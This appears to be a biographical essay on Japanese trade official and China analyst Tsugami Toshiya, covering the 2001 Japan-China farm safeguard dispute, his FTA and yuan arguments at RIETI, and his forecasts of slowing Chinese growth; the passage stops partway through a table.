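# Tsugami Toshiya: from Japanese trade official to independent analyst of China's economy

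## Trade official in Tokyo and Beijing, 1980 to 2002

Tsugami Toshiya (津上俊哉, born 1957, often written Toshiya Tsugami in English) is a Japanese analyst of the Chinese economy and a former official of Japan's trade and industry ministry. He served at the Japanese embassy in Beijing in the late 1990s and was the ministry's director for Northeast Asia in 2001, when a dispute over onions, mushrooms and floor matting became a tariff fight between Japan and China. He moved to a government research institute in 2002 and later became an independent consultant and writer.

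*Toshiya Tsugami*, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's author profile, calls him one of the most famous watchers of the Chinese economy in Japan. Authors often draft such profiles themselves, so this is weak evidence of his standing. There is better evidence that he came to the subject at a good moment. C. H. Kwan, a Hong Kong-born economist at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a policy institute attached to the trade ministry, wrote in RIETI's column *China in Transition* that most Japanese had recently worried that China would devalue its currency, default on its foreign debt or lose its banks to bad loans. Within months, the Japanese media were speculating that China would overtake Japan as the factory of the world.

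Tsugami explained the swing at a round-table that RIETI held in early 2002. He argued that Japan had built up so little knowledge of China that each new piece of information could push opinion from one extreme to the other. He also said that when the Japanese needed to decide what they wanted from the relationship, they tended to borrow American ideas about security. Having just spent four years in Beijing, he could offer readers some of the knowledge he found missing.

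### The ministry and the embassy

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran Japan's trade policy and its policy towards domestic industry. In the decades after the Second World War, its officials used licences, credit and informal instruction to steer companies, and joined negotiations when trading partners objected to Japanese exports. In January 2001 the government reorganised its ministries, and MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Tadakatsu Sano, who handled the ministry's side of that reform, then took over its Trade Policy Bureau, according to *Tadakatsu Sano*, a profile on the site of the energy-law journal OGEL.

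Tsugami graduated from the law faculty of the University of Tokyo, a traditional route into the senior civil service, and entered MITI in 1980. Three short profiles cover his government career: the Sasakawa foundation's, one that RIETI published in 2002, and *Tsugami Toshiya*, on the Japanese current-affairs site Nippon.com. None of them lists a post he held between 1980 and his departure for Beijing in 1996, a period that makes up well over half of his time in the ministry.

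The one item that may date from those years is his work on China's negotiations to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of international trade. Only the Sasakawa foundation mentions this work, and it gives no date or description of his part. To join, a country has to agree terms with the existing members, above all on how far it will cut tariffs and open its markets. China first applied in 1986 to return to the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and became a WTO member on 11 December 2001. The talks ran through most of Tsugami's career as an official, and he could have worked on them in Tokyo, Beijing or both.

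Tsugami's career is better documented from 1996. He was Counselor for Economic Affairs at the embassy in Beijing from then until 2000, and afterwards METI's director for Northeast Asia, according to a profile in RIETI's newsletter *30th Anniversary of Normalization of Japan-China Ties* (2002). In slightly different accounts, Nippon.com's editors place the second post in MITI's Trade Policy Bureau, and the Sasakawa foundation writes that he entered METI in 1980, two decades before the ministry took that name. RIETI's staff wrote their profile in September 2002, while he was a colleague, and it is the only one of the three that dates his time in Beijing.

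When Tsugami arrived at the embassy, Japanese discussion of China centred on whether the government could reform state-owned companies, and the prevailing view was gloomy. At the 2002 round-table he recalled thinking that a country with only struggling state firms could not be as vigorous as the one he saw around him. He eventually realised that the discussion had missed China's private companies, which attracted little notice because their existence was hard to reconcile with Communist Party doctrine and nobody publicised it. He regarded them as the new source of growth, and he dated his strong interest in China to that discovery.

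Masahiko Aoki, a Stanford economist who took part in the same discussion for RIETI, supported Tsugami's account by noting that state-run companies by then accounted for less than 30 percent of China's industrial output. Tsugami told his story after Japanese opinion had turned and Chinese private business had become a fashionable subject, so hindsight may have made it neater. But it does explain why he next worked in Tokyo to bring those entrepreneurs to Japan.

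### The farm trade dispute of 2001

Tsugami was director for Northeast Asia when Japan first used a WTO safeguard, an emergency restriction that a member may place on imports when a surge causes serious injury to a domestic industry. The government can impose provisional curbs for up to 200 days while it investigates. If it confirms the injury, it can then impose definitive measures, which in this case would have lasted four years.

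In *An Evaluation of Japan's First Safeguards Actions* (2004), Arata Kuno, an economist at the UFJ Institute in Tokyo, traces the pressure for import curbs to better methods of transporting and preserving fresh food, and to Japanese firms that had crops grown in Asia for sale at home. Farmers asked for protection as imports rose. A trade commission of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which relied on rural votes, pushed hardest for the curbs, with an Upper House election due in July 2001. On 22 December 2000 the government opened an investigation into imports of Welsh onions (a long green onion), shiitake mushrooms and tatami, the woven rush matting of traditional Japanese rooms. China supplied about 99 percent of the imports of each.

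On 23 April 2001 Japan imposed provisional tariff-rate quotas. Importers paid the ordinary duty up to a set tonnage and a prohibitive duty on anything above it.

| Product | Import share of Japanese market, 1996 | Import share, 2000 | Quota for 200 days (tonnes) | Duty within quota | Duty above quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh onions | 0.4% | 8.2% | 5,383 | 3.0% | 256% |
| Shiitake mushrooms | 24.5% | 38.5% | 8,003 | 4.3% | 266% |
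| Tatami matting | 29.7% | 59.4% | 7,949 | 6.0% | 106% |

These shares overstate the case for the curbs. Japanese growers shipped slightly more onions in 2000 than in 1996, and Kuno doubts that they had suffered "serious injury" as the WTO rules define it. Part of the recorded surge came from fresh onions replacing frozen ones, which the investigators had not counted. The tatami figures were worse, because some customs offices had entered the matting under a different heading until September 1999, and the switch to the correct one made recorded imports jump. The government worked from a rise of 31 percent in 1999 and nearly 50 percent in 2000. Kuno added the two headings together and found a small fall in 1999 and a rise of about 12 percent in 2000. The Ministry of Finance admitted the error in November 2001, a week after the provisional curbs had expired.

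China retaliated on 22 June with special 100 percent duties on Japanese automobiles, air conditioners, and mobile and car phones. WTO rules forbid retaliation in the first three years of a safeguard that complies with them, but China had not yet joined the WTO. Kuno reports speculation that Beijing chose these goods to divide Japanese opinion, since the heads of the three main Japan-China business associations came from Toyota, Toshiba and Matsushita, which made cars, air conditioners and phones respectively.

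Japan had far more trade at stake than China. Dawn's *China, Japan deal to end trade row* (2001), an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper, put Japan's imports of the three farm products from China at $185 million in 2000, or roughly 20 billion yen, against 66.6 billion yen of exports in the goods that China had singled out. Those exports were growing quickly and reached 63.1 billion yen in the first half of 2001, but fell to 12.1 billion in the second half, by Kuno's count. Phone sales fell from 14.5 billion yen to 44 million. Kuno warns against attributing the whole drop to retaliation, because he made no allowance for seasonal swings or the growth of Chinese demand, but he has no doubt that the loss was large.

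This put METI in an uncomfortable position, because it shared responsibility for safeguard investigations with the finance and agriculture ministries but also looked after the manufacturers now being harmed by the result. Kwan saw this as part of a general problem. In a November 2002 column, also in RIETI's *China in Transition* (2002), he argued that influence shifted between Japanese ministries with politics and public opinion, that the resulting policy was inconsistent and improvised, and that this might be one reason for the repeated friction with China.

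Officials of the two countries met in Beijing in July and again in September without result. In October the prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, met Premier Zhu Rongji in Beijing and President Jiang Zemin in Shanghai. The provisional curbs expired on 8 November, and imports from China quickly recovered. In the following week, imports of rushes were double those of a year earlier, according to The Japan Times' *China, Japan trade discussions fail once again* (2001). Takeo Hiranuma, the METI minister, met his Chinese counterpart, Shi Guangsheng, on 12 November but failed to settle the dispute. He acknowledged that farmers and their political allies were pressing harder for the full four-year measures, which Japan had to decide on by 21 December.

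The ministers reached agreement in Beijing on that last day, in a morning session of less than an hour. The Japanese prime minister's office published the terms as the *Memorandum between Japan and China on Trade Friction regarding Agricultural Products*. Japan would not impose definitive safeguards on the three products, and China would drop its 100 percent duties, which it did on 27 December. The two governments also agreed to promote "orderly trade" in the farm goods. Private organisations from both countries, whose members included producers, were to form a council to exchange information on demand, quality, output and prices.

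Pacific Forum's *From Precipice to Promise* (2002), a review of the quarter's diplomacy, judged that the deal allowed both sides to declare victory, but Koizumi conceded in *Statement by Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi* (2001) that the outcome did not meet every point Japan had raised. Japanese farmers received money instead of tariffs, including 65 billion yen in the 2002 budget for onions and other vegetables. WTO rules prohibit governments from replacing safeguards with arrangements to hold back exports. Kuno thought one council might breach this rule because officials took part in it to encourage "orderly" trade, although its stated purpose was to exchange information.

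Tsugami probably contributed to resolving the dispute, but the extent of his contribution is unknown. A director in his position would ordinarily have prepared the papers and worked on the drafts for negotiations like these. RIETI credits him, as director for Northeast Asia, with having worked successfully to solve the dispute, but this rests on RIETI's word, and RIETI employed him when it published the claim. Accounts of the negotiations name more senior people. Hitoshi Tanaka, a director-general at the Foreign Ministry, led the Japanese side in the November talks covered by The Japan Times. According to OGEL's profile, Sano dealt with the dispute and with China's WTO accession as head of the Trade Policy Bureau. Koizumi thanked Hiranuma and the agriculture minister, Tsutomu Takebe, while Pacific Forum stressed the personal efforts of Koizumi and Jiang to steady relations.

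### The Japan China Economic Conference

In September 2001, while the 100 percent duties were still in force, Tsugami organised the Japan China Economic Conference (日中経済討論会) in Osaka, a joint event of METI, RIETI and other organisations. He wanted to invite private entrepreneurs from China, whose importance he said he had noticed while living in Beijing. About 70 Chinese economists and company managers came, by Aoki's count.

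A speaker at the welcome dinner, whose text RIETI published, told them that the era had ended in which governments managed the economic relationship and the main players were state enterprises in China and large listed companies in Japan. New firms and private groups were entering on both sides, making the relationship more varied, closer and more competitive. The speaker said that even traditional industries were beginning to adapt, and gave the example of agriculture, when the onion dispute was in its fifth month. The speaker also thought the meeting might be the first of its kind in the long history of the two countries.

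The Chinese participants also received multiple-entry visas. Until then they had needed to apply for a new visa for each visit to Japan. Aoki called the change perhaps trivial, but the Chinese economist Fan Gang had recently come to Tokyo for a day and a half and told him that the trip was now as easy as going to Shanghai. Aoki hoped that regular contact would keep small misunderstandings from growing into disputes like the one over safeguards. Tsugami proposed that before RIETI's next meeting of Asian economists, they ask the Foreign Ministry to give the same visas to anyone who still lacked one.

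In September 2002 he put the number of visas at about 150, for business people who had attended the conference "in 2001 and 2002", and described the scheme as still experimental. The second conference did not take place until 7 and 8 November 2002, so the figure must include people who had yet to attend it. The scheme was tiny even at 150 visas, but Tsugami was interested in the principle that Japan could admit people from reliable companies and organisations more freely while keeping its controls on illegal immigration.

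He took a similar view of the Chinese already living in Japan. By early 2002 his division at METI was studying Chinese students, whom he expected to become valuable to Japan as ties with China deepened. When the officials began, they did not know how many students there were, how they lived or what work they found afterwards. They provisionally counted more than 40,000 in universities and graduate schools, at least another 20,000 in language schools, and about 30,000 trainees in Japanese companies. He complained that Japan was making poor use of them despite professing such interest in China.

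*2009年関西財界訪中代表団* (2009), an article by the Kansai Economic Federation (関経連) on a business delegation to Beijing, recorded that Osaka had hosted the conference every year since 2001. The federation, which represents companies in the region around Osaka, said such exchanges were part of the reason the region's trade with China roughly doubled after 2002. This probably overstates their effect, since China's trade was growing fast with most of the world. Tsugami left METI for RIETI in June 2002 and prepared the second conference from there.

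## Research fellow and author of "China's Rise", 2002 to 2004

When Tsugami joined RIETI in June 2002, he moved to the ministry's annex, where the institute had the eleventh floor. Its forerunner had been part of MITI since 1987. In April 2001 the government made the institute an incorporated administrative agency, a public body that relies on state grants but manages its own affairs. It hired researchers on fixed-term contracts, some from the ministries and others from universities, companies, non-profit groups and the media.

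A serving METI official speaks for the ministry, which often has to agree its position with other ministries first. RIETI's fellows chose their own subjects and took personal responsibility for what they wrote. Aoki, the institute's president, explained why in RIETI's *Annual Report 2003* (2003). He thought that research formulated by the institute as a whole would be less incisive, and that its substance would suffer for political reasons. The fellows could publicly disagree with government policy under their own names, although the government paid for their research and they wrote much of it with officials in mind.

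Tsugami did so within three months. Koizumi's government was preparing to privatise the four heavily indebted public corporations that ran Japan's toll highways. On 9 September 2002 Tsugami opened a new online series, the RIETI Policy Debate, by objecting to the prevailing plans. The title, which RIETI still lists, states his position that the government should stop forcing road users to pay more than they benefit and should use public funds to restore the corporations' finances. A METI director could hardly have published this, because the highways belonged to another ministry and the prime minister had made privatisation one of his main reforms. The government went ahead in 2005 and left drivers to repay most of the debt through tolls.

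Highways were related to his usual subject, China's economy. He also wrote an article called *Highways Hollowing Out Japan?*, so he probably counted high tolls among the costs driving factories abroad, many of them to China.

Later that month he gave RIETI an interview for the thirtieth anniversary of diplomatic relations between Japan and China. He said he felt no sense of accomplishment because the two countries lacked real communication. Many Japanese, he said, still thought of China as a self-centred "middle kingdom", though it now wanted to take part in the world. Many Chinese thought of Japan as militarist because they knew it only from films, television and books and had never met any Japanese. They also took the statements of Japanese ultra-rightists for common opinion, which he said hurt ordinary people. He thought the reverse was nearer the truth, since postwar Japan had made patriotism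 a taboo. The interview first appeared in Chinese, so he was defending Japan to Chinese readers as well as explaining China to the Japanese.

He also predicted that Asia's economies would integrate without anyone pushing for it, and that Japanese farmers and Chinese carmakers would suffer as a result. He expected political relations between Japan and China to make a formal arrangement difficult.

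### The case for thinking about a treaty with China

Nine months later, Tsugami developed this prediction into a full argument in *FTAs Take Off in East Asia*, an article for the June 2003 issue of the magazine *Sentaku*. A free trade agreement (FTA) is a treaty whose members remove tariffs and other barriers on most trade with one another. East Asian governments had signed few of them, which he thought unsurprising because an FTA exposes weak industries to foreign competition and produces losers as well as winners.

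In his account, Japan started the change by launching a joint study of a free trade agreement with South Korea in 1999. Singapore reacted at once and drew Japan into negotiations, which ended in an agreement in January 2002. China, complaining that it was being left out, approached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), offered remarkable concessions and signed a basic treaty in November 2002. Japan then followed China into talks with ASEAN out of a sense of crisis. Meanwhile, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand pursued separate agreements with Japan to balance ASEAN's agreement with China.

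He used Mexico to show what could happen to a country outside such agreements. Once Mexico had FTAs with the United States and the European Union, American and European manufacturers there could bring in parts from home duty-free. Their Japanese competitors still paid duty, and many had to leave Mexico. Japanese companies were safer in Asia because they already had plants across the region and could move production wherever they could trade duty-free. But Japan itself would lose as more of its factories moved away.

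Farming was the obvious obstacle to an agreement with ASEAN. As Tsugami understood the rules, an FTA could exempt up to 10 percent of the trade between its members. He doubted that Japan could fit its protected farm products within that limit in a deal with a big agricultural exporter such as Thailand, especially when ASEAN's negotiators could point to China's concessions. Success would depend on putting the national interest ahead of special interests, and the onion dispute had given him good reason to think Japan was weak at this.

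Even if Japan signed a free trade agreement (FTA) with ASEAN, it would still have none with China. ASEAN would then have free trade with both countries, putting the two larger economies at a disadvantage. In principle, Japan stood to gain from an FTA with China, since its industrial tariffs were already low and China would have to make the larger cuts. But restructuring would be painful for Japan's weak industries. Most Japanese saw China as an economic threat and hesitated to tie themselves to it, and the two countries distrusted each other's political systems. Tsugami did not expect a treaty soon.

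He was most troubled that the two economies were integrating anyway. He argued that the cost of moving people, goods and money between them had fallen so far that the benefit was equivalent to abolishing the tariffs. He offered no estimate to support this, and it cannot have been true of heavily protected goods such as rice in Japan or cars in China. His more modest claim, that companies would keep investing in China whatever governments did, was sound. He made it during the SARS outbreak, when some firms were thinking of spreading their risks to other countries, and he expected their interest in China to survive. Japan and China did not share a trade agreement until January 2022, when the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership took effect among a wider group of Asian and Pacific countries, although China had long been Japan's largest trading partner by then.

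Tsugami believed that Japan was losing more than it gained from integration, and he blamed the Japanese for this. They either did not notice the benefits, noticed them but did nothing, or wanted them but ran into obstacles at home. Since Japan could not stop integration, he proposed that it collect more of the gains.

Tsugami suggested that Japan could start by welcoming Asian investors. Carlos Ghosn's rescue of Nissan had persuaded many Japanese that foreign capital could be good for a company, but they still pictured that capital as Western. Tsugami pointed out that Taiwanese firms had already bought into Nippon Steel's semiconductor business and the flat-screen business of IBM Japan and Fujitsu. A state-owned Shanghai company had taken over a medium-sized maker of printing equipment in Tokyo. A division that its Japanese owner meant to close might still have technology and sales channels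 that such buyers valued. He admitted that employees would find it hard to adjust to a Chinese president. But he supposed that Americans had felt much the same when Toyota and Honda built plants in the United States some twenty years earlier, and had decided that jobs mattered more.

He also wanted more Asian tourists. A government panel was discussing how to raise the number of foreign visitors from 5 million to 10 million a year, and the growth would have to come from Asia. Wealthy Taiwanese already paid 50,000 yen a night to stay at high-class Japanese inns, partly because they enjoyed spending money in Japan. China had plenty of rich people too, but Japan would have to change its immigration policy to attract them. Japan did pass 10 million visitors in 2013, and most of them came from South Korea, Taiwan, mainland China and Hong Kong.

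His remaining proposal was to "import" talented young people from China. American and European institutions were using visas and scholarships to recruit Chinese and Indian students before they graduated. Japanese manufacturers were counting on research to stay ahead, and he saw no way for them to beat that combined pool of talent with Japanese researchers alone. He had made a similar complaint at METI about the Chinese students already in Japan. All of these proposals, he wrote, required the Japanese to stop looking down on the rest of Asia.

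### Edward Lincoln's reply

Edward Lincoln, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the article a typical Japanese analysis. The two men argued on an online Japan-US forum, and RIETI's *Don't exaggerate the significance of Asian FTAs* reproduces the exchange.

Lincoln thought Tsugami had exaggerated Japan's role. Singapore seemed to have approached Japan as part of an existing effort to depend less on its ASEAN neighbours after the financial crisis of 1997. Lincoln also found it implausible that China had approached ASEAN because of Japan's talks with Singapore.

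Tsugami conceded that Singapore had made the first approach, in the summer of 1999. But he believed it must have done so partly because of the unexpected news that spring that Japan was exploring an FTA with South Korea. He also admitted to writing provocatively. Some Japanese policymakers saw China's agreement with ASEAN as a plot to reduce Japan's standing in the region, and he wanted to tell them that Japan had inadvertently started the process.

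He then argued more fully that Chinese leaders had acted defensively. They were not worried about Singapore as such, but they feared that Japan would build a network of preferential agreements around itself while neighbouring countries were growing nervous about Chinese competition, and that China would end up isolated just as it completed its long negotiations to join the WTO.

This claim differs from the chain in the original article and is more convincing. The dates fit both versions. Zhu Rongji proposed studying a free trade area to ASEAN's leaders in November 2000, a month after Japan and Singapore had agreed to open formal negotiations. But the dates don't show that one event caused the next, and Tsugami cited no Chinese official or document, although he had been at the embassy in Beijing until that year. Lincoln had no direct evidence either. His account of Singapore is compatible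 with Tsugami's, since a government that already wanted partners outside ASEAN could have responded eagerly to the news from Seoul and Tokyo.

Lincoln had a stronger case about Japan's progress. Governments had created about 100 of these agreements in the previous decade, and Japan had signed one. Several years of study groups had not led to negotiations with either South Korea or ASEAN. Tsugami blamed the first delay on South Korea, saying that it had politely declined to announce negotiations at a recent summit, partly because it worried about China's reaction. He gave way on Southeast Asia. In his article he had written that Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand were already negotiating with Japan, but in his reply he called these agreements "quite uncertain" and the talks "more or less" under way. Formal negotiations with the three countries began only in early 2004.

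Lincoln also accused him of extolling an FTA with China, which Lincoln said was nowhere on the Japanese government's agenda, probably for good reason, since China had yet to carry out many of its WTO commitments. This misread an article that had called such a treaty a distant prospect, though RIETI may have encouraged the mistake by publishing it under a headline that described the absence of a Japan-China FTA as a loss. Tsugami answered that he had only argued for facing reality. He did want officials to start thinking about a treaty, because it would help push reform in Japan and because a shared idea of where East Asia was heading would ease the suspicion with which Japanese and Chinese officials viewed each other's agreements. Otherwise, he warned, that suspicion could chill the whole movement, as it had already begun to do in South Korea.

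Lincoln objected to all FTAs on principle and regretted his own government's enthusiasm for them, so he had no reason to want Japan to catch up. Neither man pursued this disagreement, although it mattered more than who had approached whom.

### Exports and the yuan

By the end of 2003 Japanese opinion was swinging again, this time in China's favour. On 9 December Tsugami reported in *What Do Surging Exports to China Implicate?* that Japan had exported 5.41 trillion yen of goods to China between January and October, against 2.62 trillion in the same months of 2000. Exports had more than doubled in three years, growing about 27 percent a year. Makers of steel, chemicals, household electronics, mobile phones and construction equipment were benefiting.

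He added Hong Kong to the total for April to September, because many goods bound for the mainland passed through it:

| Destination of Japanese exports, April to September 2003 | Trillion yen |
|---|---|
| United States | 6.69 |
| China and Hong Kong | 5.07 |
| China, Hong Kong and Taiwan | 6.79 |

He calculated that, at that pace, exports to China and Hong Kong would overtake those to the United States within two or three years. They did so in 2007, about a year later than he projected.

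Japan also had a surplus of 881.9 billion yen with China and Hong Kong in those six months. Tsugami wrote that China's leaders would have complained about this ten years earlier. He supposed that they now kept quiet because their neighbours already regarded China as an economic threat. Large Japanese companies had mostly stopped talking about that threat, and business people were coming to see China as a benefactor.

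The tone is much more cheerful than in June, when he described integration as a heavy net loss for Japan. He reconciled the two views partly by distinguishing large manufacturers, which were benefiting from China, from small and medium-sized firms, which were losing orders as their customers moved there. Subcontractors with no products of their own suffered most.

His suggestion for these smaller firms drew on the takeover of the Tokyo printing-equipment maker he had mentioned in June. Its new Chinese owners had cut costs and increased sales, especially to China. Someone familiar with the takeover told him that the owners had checked every part the company bought and found many too expensive, but also many that they could get only in Japan. Tsugami wondered whether other Chinese buyers might order such parts from small Japanese suppliers. The buyers lacked the contacts, and he thought the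 Japanese technicians who had lost their jobs and gone to advise Chinese firms could act as brokers, though most people in Japan regarded them as a leak of technology. The idea was inventive, but it rested on a single takeover that he knew about second-hand.

He also argued that closer trade required cooperation on currencies. China pegged the yuan to the US dollar, so whenever the dollar moved against the yen, the yuan moved with it and disrupted Japanese companies' plans. Tsugami thought the yuan would eventually have to rise, but he did not want it to float freely. He recommended that China stabilize it against a basket of currencies, which would keep it somewhere between the dollar and the yen.

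His colleague Kwan was more eager for a change. RIETI's *Research Themes* lists a paper by Kwan from the same year arguing that China should revalue the yuan for its own benefit rather than Japan's. In the title of a column on 24 February 2004, Tsugami questioned media reports of a revaluation before the end of the year and pointed to "inflation prevention" as the thing to understand. A central bank defending a fixed rate against upward pressure has to buy dollars with newly created money, which can push up prices at home. A higher exchange rate eases that pressure and makes imports cheaper. Tsugami was right to doubt the reports, as China left the rate alone in 2004. It raised the yuan by 2.1 percent in July 2005 and announced that it would manage the currency with reference to a basket of currencies.

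### *China's Rise*

Tsugami had set out his general position at greater length in his first book, *China's Rise* (『中国台頭』), subtitled "What Must Japan Do?". The Nikkei newspaper's publishing arm released it in January 2003, when he had been at RIETI for only seven months, so he must have drawn heavily on what he had learned as an official. He told Lincoln that the book elaborated on the arguments in his reply: integration with China was under way with or without a treaty, and Japan was losing by it because it had failed to reform itself and change its attitude.

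In the book, Tsugami argued against the theory of a "Chinese economic threat", which had spread through Japan during its long slump. According to RIETI, he called the theory a flight from reality, in which people saw what they wanted to see and ignored the rest. Kwan also dismissed it as emotional in a book of his own, arguing that Japan and China were at different stages of development and so made different things. Tsugami relied more on his experience in Beijing and at the ministry, and put more weight on what Japan could gain by letting in Chinese people and money. He later wrote a much less hopeful book, *The End of China's Rise*.

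*China's Rise* won the Suntory Prize for Social Sciences and Humanities, according to Tsugami's Nippon.com profile, which doesn't give the year or category. The book probably won in 2003 or 2004, given when it was published, and its natural category would be Political Science and Economics, one of the prize's four.

The award is better evidence of his standing than a profile, because selection committees choose the winners. According to the Suntory Foundation's *Suntory Prize for Social Sciences and Humanities*, they look for original work with a broad view of society and culture, and particularly for rising critics or researchers. Winners receive a plaque and three million yen. The foundation honoured 395 people between 1979 and 2025, or about eight a year. According to its *List of Winners*, twelve of the thirteen people who won for politics and economics from 2019 to 2025 worked at universities,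 whereas Tsugami had spent two decades as a trade official before he published his first book.

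## Independent consultant and critic of China's growth model, 2004 to 2017

Tsugami was still writing for RIETI in February 2004. He later left government service and now heads Tsugami Workshop (津上工作室), which the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes as an independent consultancy on business in China. Neither the foundation nor Nippon.com's *Tsugami Toshiya* gives a date or reason for his departure, or mentions any job between RIETI and the consultancy.

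He was running the firm by 25 July 2013, when he lectured to a study group on trade and the risks of doing business with China. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, many of its officials attended the group's meetings. Tsugami spoke about the outlook for China's economy and how Japanese companies there were faring after the previous year's anti-Japanese demonstrations. The other outside lecturers were a senior diplomat from the American embassy and the head of the Foreign Ministry's economic partnership division.

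He also kept writing books, six in all by the Sasakawa foundation's count. The first, *China's Rise*, won the Suntory Prize in 2003, according to the foundation. *The End of China's Rise* (『中国台頭の終焉』) came out in 2013, again from Nikkei's publishing arm. The sixth, on a US-China "trade war", is probably 『「米中経済戦争」の内実を読み解く』 and came out in July, most likely in 2017. The other three appear to be 『岐路に立つ中国』 ("China at a Crossroads"), 『中国停滞の核心』 ("The Core of China's Stagnation") and 『巨龍の苦闘』 ("The Giant Dragon's Struggle").

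### *The End of China's Rise*

According to Kwan's May 2014 RIETI column, *Is “China as Number 1” Ultimately an Illusion?*, Tsugami concluded in the 2013 book that China would grow by about 5 percent a year at best and that its GDP would never overtake that of the United States. At the time, China was reporting growth of nearly 8 percent, and the Tokyo Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, had estimated that China's GDP would pass that of the United States in 2026. Kwan had predicted the same year in a 2009 book.

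A fuller version of the argument appears in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The Future Economic Growth of China and Security in East Asia* (2013), a paper for a joint commission with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. This was probably the commission that the two organisations set up that year, described in CSIS's *U.S.-Japan Commission on the Future of the Alliance*. The paper names no author, but Tsugami very probably wrote it, because it contains the same forecast as the book and the same division into short-, medium- and long-term problems.

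Tsugami began with the three ways an economy can grow: more workers, more capital, or more productive use of both. In the 2000s China grew in all three ways. About 200 million people left the countryside for jobs in coastal cities, households saved more, and companies adopted foreign technology and faced more competition after China joined the WTO. Tsugami dated the end of this period to around 2007. Exports had peaked as a share of GDP in 2006, and wages were rising because the countryside no longer had surplus workers willing to move for unchanged pay, a stage economists call the Lewisian turning point. He put China's underlying growth from then on at about 5 percent and attributed the much higher official figures to a burst of investment.

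That burst followed the 2008 financial crisis, when the government announced a 4-trillion-yuan investment programme. Bank loans and the money supply doubled within four years, and the easy money raised the extra investment to 10 trillion yuan. By 2012, companies owned directly by the central government had liabilities of 25.3 trillion yuan and net profits of 1.1 trillion, so a rise of one percentage point in their interest rates would have taken nearly a quarter of their profits. Many loans from the boom were falling due before the projects had earned enough to repay them, so borrowers were refinancing at rates above 10 percent through "shadow banking", mostly trust loans and similar products outside ordinary bank lending.

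Tsugami thought investment therefore had to slow, and that this would be painful. Investment was supplying about half of China's 8 percent growth. If investment merely stayed at the previous year's level, growth would fall to around 4 percent.

Tsugami saw state dominance as the next problem, for the years up to 2020. With wages rising, China needed productivity to rise even faster, but the state sector was absorbing much of the gain from growth. Banks earned an interest margin of 3 percentage points, worth about 3 trillion yuan a year. State companies dominated finance, communications and energy, where they avoided competition and invested too little, which left university graduates short of good jobs. Tsugami wanted the government to shrink the state sector and to move local authorities from building infrastructure to providing schools, health care and pensions, especially for rural migrants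 who could not use these services in the cities. Officials and state companies had strong reasons to resist, and he expected growth to drop sharply by 2020 if they succeeded.

Tsugami's demographic argument was his most precise. China's 2010 census found a fertility rate of 1.18 children per woman, while the United Nations had assumed 1.77 in its 2008 projections. Chinese experts suspected that parents had hidden children from census-takers to avoid fines, and put the true rate at about 1.4. Tsugami calculated that at this rate the population would start to shrink in the early 2020s, about ten years sooner than most people expected.

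This proved right. China's population peaked in 2021, the economist Tomoyuki Fukumoto notes in *China’s Medium- and Long-Term Growth Outlook and Constraints* (2024). As late as 2019, the United Nations had expected the decline to begin in 2032.

Tsugami based his claim about the United States on arithmetic. China's GDP was about half of America's in 2013. If China grew by 5 percent a year and the United States by 2 percent, China would reach only about two-thirds of the American level by 2020, and its ageing population would then slow its growth further.

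### From optimism to pessimism

Ten years earlier Tsugami had told the Japanese to profit from China's growth, which he expected private companies to drive. He probably still had faith in those companies, but the 2013 paper describes how policy had turned against them. In the late 1990s, when Tsugami was at the embassy, Jiang Zemin and Zhu Rongji were short of money and shrank the state sector to make room for private business. The boom after WTO entry then repaired the finances of the government and its companies, and the pressure for reform faded. Under Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao the state sector expanded again, and in 2009 the investment programme brought it a huge number of orders. The labour shortage and the census results also came after his first book.

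Tsugami was still arguing against Japanese fear of China. He believed that the expectation of China overtaking the United States was dangerous in itself. It had made the Chinese overconfident, and after 2009 their government became less willing to compromise over territory. It had also persuaded some Japanese that time was against them. He called these the same illusion seen from different angles.

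The author even attributed the decision to buy the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, to this expectation. Shintaro Ishihara, the governor of Tokyo, had announced in April 2012 that the city planned to buy them from their private owner. The author offered no evidence that GDP forecasts influenced Ishihara, and conceded that Ishihara's political intent was unknown.

### Kwan's objection

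Kwan called Tsugami the most active of the pessimists about China's economy. Kwan agreed that debt, state dominance and ageing were holding growth back, but did not think they would end China's rise soon. China's GDP per head was $6,747 in 2013, against $53,101 in the United States, so it could still grow quickly by adopting technology and industries that richer countries already had. Even so, Kwan thought the Peking University economist Justin Yifu Lin was too optimistic in expecting 8 percent growth to continue.

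Kwan then calculated when China would overtake the United States, assuming American growth of 2.5 percent a year throughout:

| Scenario | China's growth, 2014–2020 | 2021–2030 | From 2031 | Yearly real rise of the yuan against the dollar | China passes the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 8% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 2021 |
| Standard | 7% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 2024 |
| Pessimistic | 6% | 4% | 3% | 0% | 2077 |

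He considered it very likely that China would eventually come first, but his own table gives less reason for confidence. Taking one percentage point off China's growth and two off the yuan's rise delays this by 53 years, and Tsugami's forecast of 5 percent growth was only slightly below the rate in the pessimistic case.

### Talks in Washington

Tsugami spoke about China's economy at CSIS on 10 March 2017. USC's announcement of the event, *Diagnosing the Chinese Economy* (2017), describes him as a frequent commentator on Japanese television. International financial institutions had warned about China's rising debt, and the organisers wanted to know whether China could avoid a hard landing and what it could learn from Japan's experience. He also spoke at the Wilson Center's *Hot, Cold, or Just Right?*, an undated discussion in Washington of China's outlook and its effect on Japan and the United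 States, which also covered the growing divide between Chinese services and manufacturing.

These notices give the organisers' questions but not his answers. The 2013 paper, however, already contained one lesson from Japan. Over the previous decade or so, Japan's economy had grown more slowly than any other major developed economy, but its growth per working-age person had been the fastest. Its workers were doing well, but there were fewer of them, and the author expected the same in China.

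### How the forecast has held up

The forecast of 5 percent at best was too low. On the low-growth path in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation paper, public debt could reach about 300 percent of GDP by 2050, instead of the 107 percent estimated in a Chinese magazine. The table compares that path with official growth. The averages up to 2023 are from Fukumoto, and the 2025 figure is from Tsugami (2025), *「パックスチャイナ」は来ない* ("No Pax China Is Coming").

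| Period | Low-growth path in the 2013 paper | Official growth |
|---|---|---|
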